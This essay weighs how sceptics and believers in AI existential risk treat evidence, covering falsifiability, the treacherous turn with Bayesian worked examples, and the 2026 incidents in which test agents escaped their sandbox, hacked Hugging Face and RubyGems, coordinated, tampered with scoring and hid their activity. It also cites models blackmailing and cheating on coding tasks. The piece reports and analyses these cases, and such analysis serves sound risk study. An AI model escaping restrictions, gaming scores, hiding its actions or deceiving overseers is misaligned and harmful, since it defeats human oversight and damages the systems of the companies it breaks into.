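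Different priors and different views of how much theory is worth fit the results best. They explain why people could describe each other's arguments fairly well yet barely change their minds. They also explain why sceptics who were unmoved by a theoretical solution said they would become ten times as worried if testers found dangerous abilities in a real system. People who were only being loyal to their group would have had less reason to name a result that would count against their view, though it is easier to name such a result in advance than to accept it later.

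## What evidence would sceptics and believers accept?

The sceptics in the 2023 study named a test result that would make them ten times as worried about AI. In November 2025, Barnett and colleagues argued that Yudkowsky and Soares's case for doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* can't be tested in this way because its theory is unfalsifiable. They run an AI company, which is a reason to check their argument but not to discard it.

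A claim is *falsifiable* if some possible observation would show it to be false. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because one black swan would refute it. Barnett and colleagues want the theory to predict something about the AI systems that people already use. They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence for their theory that present training methods give AI systems strange preferences that nobody can predict. In an online appendix, they list six kinds of behaviour that they say fit the theory. For example, one model resorted to blackmail, another regularly cheated on programming tasks, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that humans do all these things too, so the list fits a theory of human drives better. They add that such behaviour is rare, since millions of people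 use AI every day, often in situations that its training never covered, and hardly ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an AI's good behaviour little weight as evidence that it is safe. They argue that a company trains a chatbot until it says that it is friendly, so it would say so whatever was going on inside it. Barnett and colleagues object that you could cast suspicion on anyone this way. A co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but nobody believes that without specific evidence.

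When a colleague brings cookies to work, this is weak evidence that they are safe to eat, because a poisoner would bring them too. You trust her because you already knew that hardly anyone poisons the people they work with. The example therefore depends on a low prior probability of harm, and sceptics and believers disagree about what that prior should be for AI.

Both sides defend their priors with theory. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for reproducing but produced people who love ice cream. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can adjust only the genome, which holds very little of what is in a brain, while training adjusts every part of a neural network directly. They think training is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too. This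 may well be the better analogy, but Barnett and colleagues can't use it while refusing to count theoretical arguments as evidence.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay also objected to counting only empirical evidence. Theory can be evidence. An engineer can calculate that a bridge will collapse before anyone builds it. But people trust the calculation because the same theory has worked for thousands of other bridges, and no theory has a similar record of predicting what a trained AI system will want.

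Another reply is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it early. Suppose an engineer says a dam will burst if the water rises above a level it has never reached, and the owner says it will hold. Until the water gets that high, both expect the valley to stay dry, so neither claim has been tested. An outsider should be suspicious of great confidence in a claim that nobody can yet test. This is a problem for a book with "everyone dies" in its title and for a sceptic who puts the risk at one in a million, but much less so for someone who puts it at 10%.

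Barnett and colleagues' best point is about Yudkowsky and Soares's record. They say the two writers didn't anticipate language models or how easy it would be to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, and later claimed their theory had been compatible with both all along. If that is right, the theory may still be true, but the people who use it haven't shown that they can predict much with it.

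### What would change a critic's mind?

Barnett and colleagues don't say what would persuade them that they are wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares think there is a gap between an AI system being too weak to kill us and being strong enough to succeed, and that once AI has crossed it, any solution has to work on the first attempt. Barnett and colleagues ask why the change should be so sharp. They point out that nobody could easily shut Microsoft down, but it couldn't take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar intermediate stage, in which people can find and fix problems, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

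This suggests that two observations should worry sceptics. One is a jump in capability so fast that the intermediate stage lasts only weeks. The other is a kind of misbehaviour that returns in each new model after developers have fixed it, and does more damage or becomes harder to detect each time. A sceptic who responds to every such case by saying the next version will fix it has a theory as flexible as the one Barnett and colleagues criticise.

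### The treacherous turn

Believers discount good behaviour because a dangerous AI system may behave just like a safe one while it is weak. If it has goals that its makers didn't intend, it may understand that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. It therefore does best by cooperating, which also earns it more trust and resources, until it is strong enough to win. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called the point at which it stops cooperating the *treacherous turn*.

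This is possible, but it can't excuse every result, because the credences you might have after a test must still average out to the one you have now. If H is the claim that AI poses an existential risk and M is misbehaviour in the test, then

$$P(H) = P(M)\,P(H|M) + P(\text{not }M)\,P(H|\text{not }M)$$

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is real. She expects a model to misbehave in a test with 60% probability if it is real and 30% if it isn't, which makes the overall probability of misbehaviour 33%. If she sees misbehaviour, her credence rises to 18%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 6%. The average of these, weighted by the probability of each result, is still 10%, so she can't decide in advance that misbehaviour will make her more worried but its absence will leave her credence unchanged.

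She can expect the two results to move her by very different amounts, though. All four people in this table start at 10%:

| Chance of misbehaviour if the risk is real | Chance if it isn't | Credence after misbehaviour | Credence after good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 53% | 9.6% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 3.6% | 12.5% |

In the second row, a believer can give good behaviour almost no weight, but only if they think this kind of misbehaviour is improbable even if the risk is real. If it does happen, they can treat it as a shock but can't say they expected it. The last row follows from taking the treacherous turn very seriously. If dangerous systems are good at hiding, a model that misbehaves openly is probably badly made, so misbehaviour should be reassuring and good behaviour slightly alarming. A believer who cites both blackmail in one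 test and perfect behaviour in the next as signs of danger is relying on two incompatible rows of the table.

Good behaviour in many tests can also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the outsider's 10% credence is split equally between dangerous systems that would hide their goals and dangerous systems that wouldn't. A thousand clean tests could rule out the second kind, but a system that hides its goals in one test will hide them in every test. Her credence would fall to about 5.3% and stay there. To lower it further, she needs evidence about whether systems hide their goals, such as tests of whether models can detect when someone is watching, or records of the reasoning they write out before they act.

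### Why nobody has settled this by experiment

Nielsen, who trained as a physicist, compares the dispute with the one over time dilation, relativity's finding that a moving clock runs slow. As a teenager he thought this was obviously wrong, but so many facts depended on it that he had to accept it. Physicists settled the matter quickly, and today only cranks dispute it. He asks readers to imagine that physicists had instead split into two tribes over time dilation. He thinks that is roughly the situation with AI, where people change their minds about small things but rarely about big ones unless their friends do.

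He first blamed the quality of the work. Later he decided that the problem is intrinsically hard, and gave three reasons, which he calls persuasion paradoxes:

1. The most convincing case for the risk would be a detailed, workable route to extinction. Publishing one would help to bring extinction about.
2. A strong enough argument would lead people to prevent the disaster, and so make its own prediction false.
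3. If people can describe a route in detail, it doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find it. It therefore can't show what only a superintelligence could do.

Nielsen says these obstacles exist whether the fears are well founded or "total baloney". They also make it hard to argue against the risk, since a sceptic can't examine a route to catastrophe that nobody has described. An investor complained to him that doomers never explain convincingly how things will go wrong. Nielsen sympathised, but thought the vagueness was something to be thankful for.

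The first paradox applies mostly to weapons. Researchers can show that AI agents break out of a test environment without teaching anyone to make a virus, so the paradox doesn't excuse vagueness about whether AI systems will seek power. The second will be a problem for years. If companies tighten their controls and no disaster follows, believers will say that the warnings worked, and sceptics will say that there was never any danger. An outsider could check who is right by looking at how often the new controls stopped something.

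Nielsen also separates part of the question from AI. He imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is an easy recipe that would let a bright teenager with $10,000 and a month to spare destroy the world. Many people can't conceive of such a recipe, but a good number of the imaginative scientists he has asked find it plausible. Someone sure that no such recipe exists has less to fear from AI that speeds up science, however badly the AI behaves in tests. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argues that this kind of destructive power is the fundamental danger, and that many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue AI implausible. If he is right, evidence about rogue agents tests only part of the case for existential risk.

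### The agents that left their test

That part got its most public test so far in July 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of two of its models with some of the usual safeguards deliberately switched off. The models escaped from their restricted environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's explanation, as Kumari reports in *Decoded*, was that the models became "hyperfocused" on finding other ways to get the answers. Hugging Face said the intruders had got into a limited set of internal datasets and obtained several credentials. It found no evidence that they had tampered with anything it offers to the public.

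METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a review in August. *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*, in The Indian Express, reports that the agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and shared their findings. Some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended. Some agents tried to interfere with the scoring, and others looked for ways to hide part of their activity. According to METR's figures, cited by Shin in *AI doomsday fears are real, but panic isn’t the answer*, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack.

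More cases soon came to light. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that Anthropic disclosed four hacks by its agents and Meta disclosed one. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also reached RubyGems, a code repository used by programmers worldwide. The researchers who discovered this said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Outsiders can't easily tell which description is fairer, because most of the records belong to the companies.

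### Who changed their mind?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers behind the August review, wrote that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She worried that future swarms of agents would cover their tracks better, so there might never be another warning this clear. DT Next's *Loss of control* quotes Soares as saying that the incident was possibly a "big moment" for the world and "in a sense, GPT's first felony". He took it as a sign that nobody has worked out how to make AI care about humanity, though he thinks engineers could solve the problem given enough time.

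Cotra's 50% describes how far the agents got towards a takeover, not a probability, and it depends on what you measure. The agents escaped, cooperated and tried to hide, which is a good part of what believers expect in a takeover. If you measure by the harm they did, they were nowhere near halfway.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in their essay "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test AI, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

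But Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support another of their ideas, the *continuity hypothesis*. Rogue agents attracted worldwide attention while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore see rogue agents mainly as a security problem. They would put extra money into *control* before alignment. Control means measures that limit what an agent can do, whatever its goals are. They also criticise security specialists who blame everything on negligence. Known methods would have stopped this attack, they say, but stopping more capable agents will require better ones.

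The journalist Eoin Higgins did not change his mind. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (2026), he says that OpenAI hadn't properly restricted the agents, which simply followed a logical path to an outside server, and that journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful its products are. He is right that the first accounts came from companies with products to sell. But poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why they then broke into another company's systems. His claim that they weren't really hacking is also hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's account, in which they collected credentials and moved from one part of the company's network to another.

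Some outsiders were partly persuaded. A software engineer writing in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026) was still unpersuaded by many of the doom scenarios in December. But the engineer had always assumed that a program stays inside the environment its makers build, and wrote that the agents "violated assumptions I once considered basic". DT Next's journalist met Soares in May and decided that an article about existential risk would be premature at best, then wrote one after the attacks. Shin, an editorial writer in Seoul, found the more careful sceptics persuasive and the reports shocking.

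These reactions are less contradictory than they look, because the same evidence can count against some sceptics' views and not others'. Anyone who thought software does only what people allow it to do would have considered the incidents very improbable, so the engineer was right to change their view a lot. The incidents were much less surprising for Barnett and colleagues, who had already listed *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a good score in a way its makers didn't intend, among the most plausible future risks. The incidents may be about as likely on their view as on Soares's, which would make the likelihood ratio quite close to 1.

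Even a large change in the probability of one premise may not change the conclusion much. Suppose an outsider had adopted Carlsmith's figures, and the incidents led her to raise his third premise, about how hard it is to build systems that don't seek power, from 40% to 60%. Her overall estimate would rise from about 5% to about 8%. An attack on one company is little evidence about whether AI could permanently disempower nearly everyone.

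Both sides also have to accept evidence against their own views. If Soares counts the attack as support for his view, a summer without any incidents should have made him slightly less worried. If clumsy, visible misbehaviour supports the continuity hypothesis, a serious, well-hidden attack with no smaller ones before it should count heavily against that hypothesis. In less extreme cases, outsiders can watch whether later incidents take longer to discover and do more damage. The record will always leave out incidents that nobody discovers, so it would help if companies planted misbehaving agents in their own systems and published how many their staff caught.

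### Would a warning come in time?

Some sceptics accept that AI could become dangerous but expect people to stop it first. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the *checkpoints for intervention* argument. Before a superintelligence could destroy humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to terrible weapons and fail to switch it off. At each of these points they could decide differently. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamper-proof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" (He has since said that AI could pose an existential risk, mainly through people who misuse it.)

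Swoboda and colleagues have little faith in checkpoints that come after someone has built a superintelligence. Such a system could make money on the financial markets, persuade people to help it, hack into what it needed and keep copies of itself in many places. Another version of the argument is that it would look after us because it needed us for electricity and computer chips, as we need plants for oxygen. Swoboda and colleagues doubt that it would depend on us for long. Even if it did for a while, that would only give it a reason to wait, and to keep us until machines could do the work.

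But much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. If a system is far better than people at everything, including persuasion and hacking, people can't stop it. The argument is more convincing about earlier systems, which Barnett and colleagues expect to be able to resist control only in some circumstances.

Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising, but say that people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then cooperate to stop anyone from building it. Recognising the danger could be difficult because new abilities often appear without warning and developers understand little of how their models work. Cooperation could also be difficult, since no leading company joined when thousands of people signed the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause.

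The events of 2026 bear on both. Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* reports that OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it, so the answer to Schmidt's question was no, at least inside the company responsible. But Hugging Face did notice, and investigators could reconstruct much of what had happened because the agents had left so many messages. Singal also reports that OpenAI later decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns, and The Indian Express reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development. That is more restraint than in 2023, but only one company has held back one product, and the argument depends on every company and country stopping at the same point.

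### Where the 2023 crux stands

The best crux in the 2023 study was whether testers would find by the end of 2030 that AI models can survive and spread on their own outside the laboratory. The agents in the Hugging Face attack did some of this. They escaped, took credentials and worked across thousands of short-lived computing environments. Shin reports that for a while it was hard to know whether OpenAI had stopped all of them.

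A positive answer would also require testers to conclude that models can set themselves up on other people's computers and keep running when someone makes a serious effort to stop them. Much depends on how strictly testers interpret this, because running a few spare copies on rented machines is far easier than taking over secure computing centres. The answer looks closer to "yes" than it did in 2023, but a damaging break-in doesn't settle the question.

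If testers find these abilities by 2030, the typical believer will have earned some credit for forecasting the AI of the 2020s, having thought this result more likely than the typical sceptic did. The Forecasting Research Institute asks, but does not answer, how far anyone should then trust the side that forecast better about 2100.

Asking the same 22 people again now would show whether the sceptics respond to real incidents as they said they would.

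### What two rival camps agreed on

In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. It appeared in the same month as "AI as Normal Technology", and many readers saw the two as opposites. That July, some people from both teams spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. In November they published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

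In the statement, *strong AGI* means systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at the level of the best people but faster and more cheaply. Both teams expected AI to behave like a normal technology until such systems were built. Both considered alignment unsolved, and wanted people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to avoid giving AI control of critical systems.

They agreed so much about the next few years that most of the news in that period can't show which of them is right:

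| Observation | *AI 2027* team | Kapoor and Narayanan |
|---|---|---|
| AI outscores experts on nearly all of 2025's benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Not very surprising | Not very surprising |
| AI fully automates AI research | Capabilities then leap ahead | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, may limit the gains |
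| Strong AGI exists and is in use within a decade | More likely than not | Their view has failed or is no longer useful |

The last row answers the question that Barnett and colleagues left open. Kapoor and Narayanan have said what would show that they were wrong, and that their whole thesis is more likely to be mistaken if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. The *AI 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI, so its absence in 2029 would be little evidence against them, but if it still hadn't arrived by 2040, that would count strongly against them.

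Both teams wrote that before strong AGI, AI would mostly be a tool that couldn't operate on its own for long periods. That already looks doubtful, because a year later Anthropic claimed that Claude had directed other agents for eight days without a person involved at each step. If that claim is true, both teams were wrong about the same thing, so the error gives an outsider no reason to prefer either team.

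The third row could produce an answer soonest. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* team says its biggest disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan is whether AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within the next two to ten years. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle this, because both teams expected partial automation to speed up research somewhat. They would disagree about what happens as AI takes over the rest of the work. If AI's share keeps growing but the pace levels off, the bottlenecks Kapoor and Narayanan describe are probably real, but if the pace keeps doubling, they probably aren't. The two teams said in their statement that they were working together on measurements that would distinguish between their predicted futures before either arrives.
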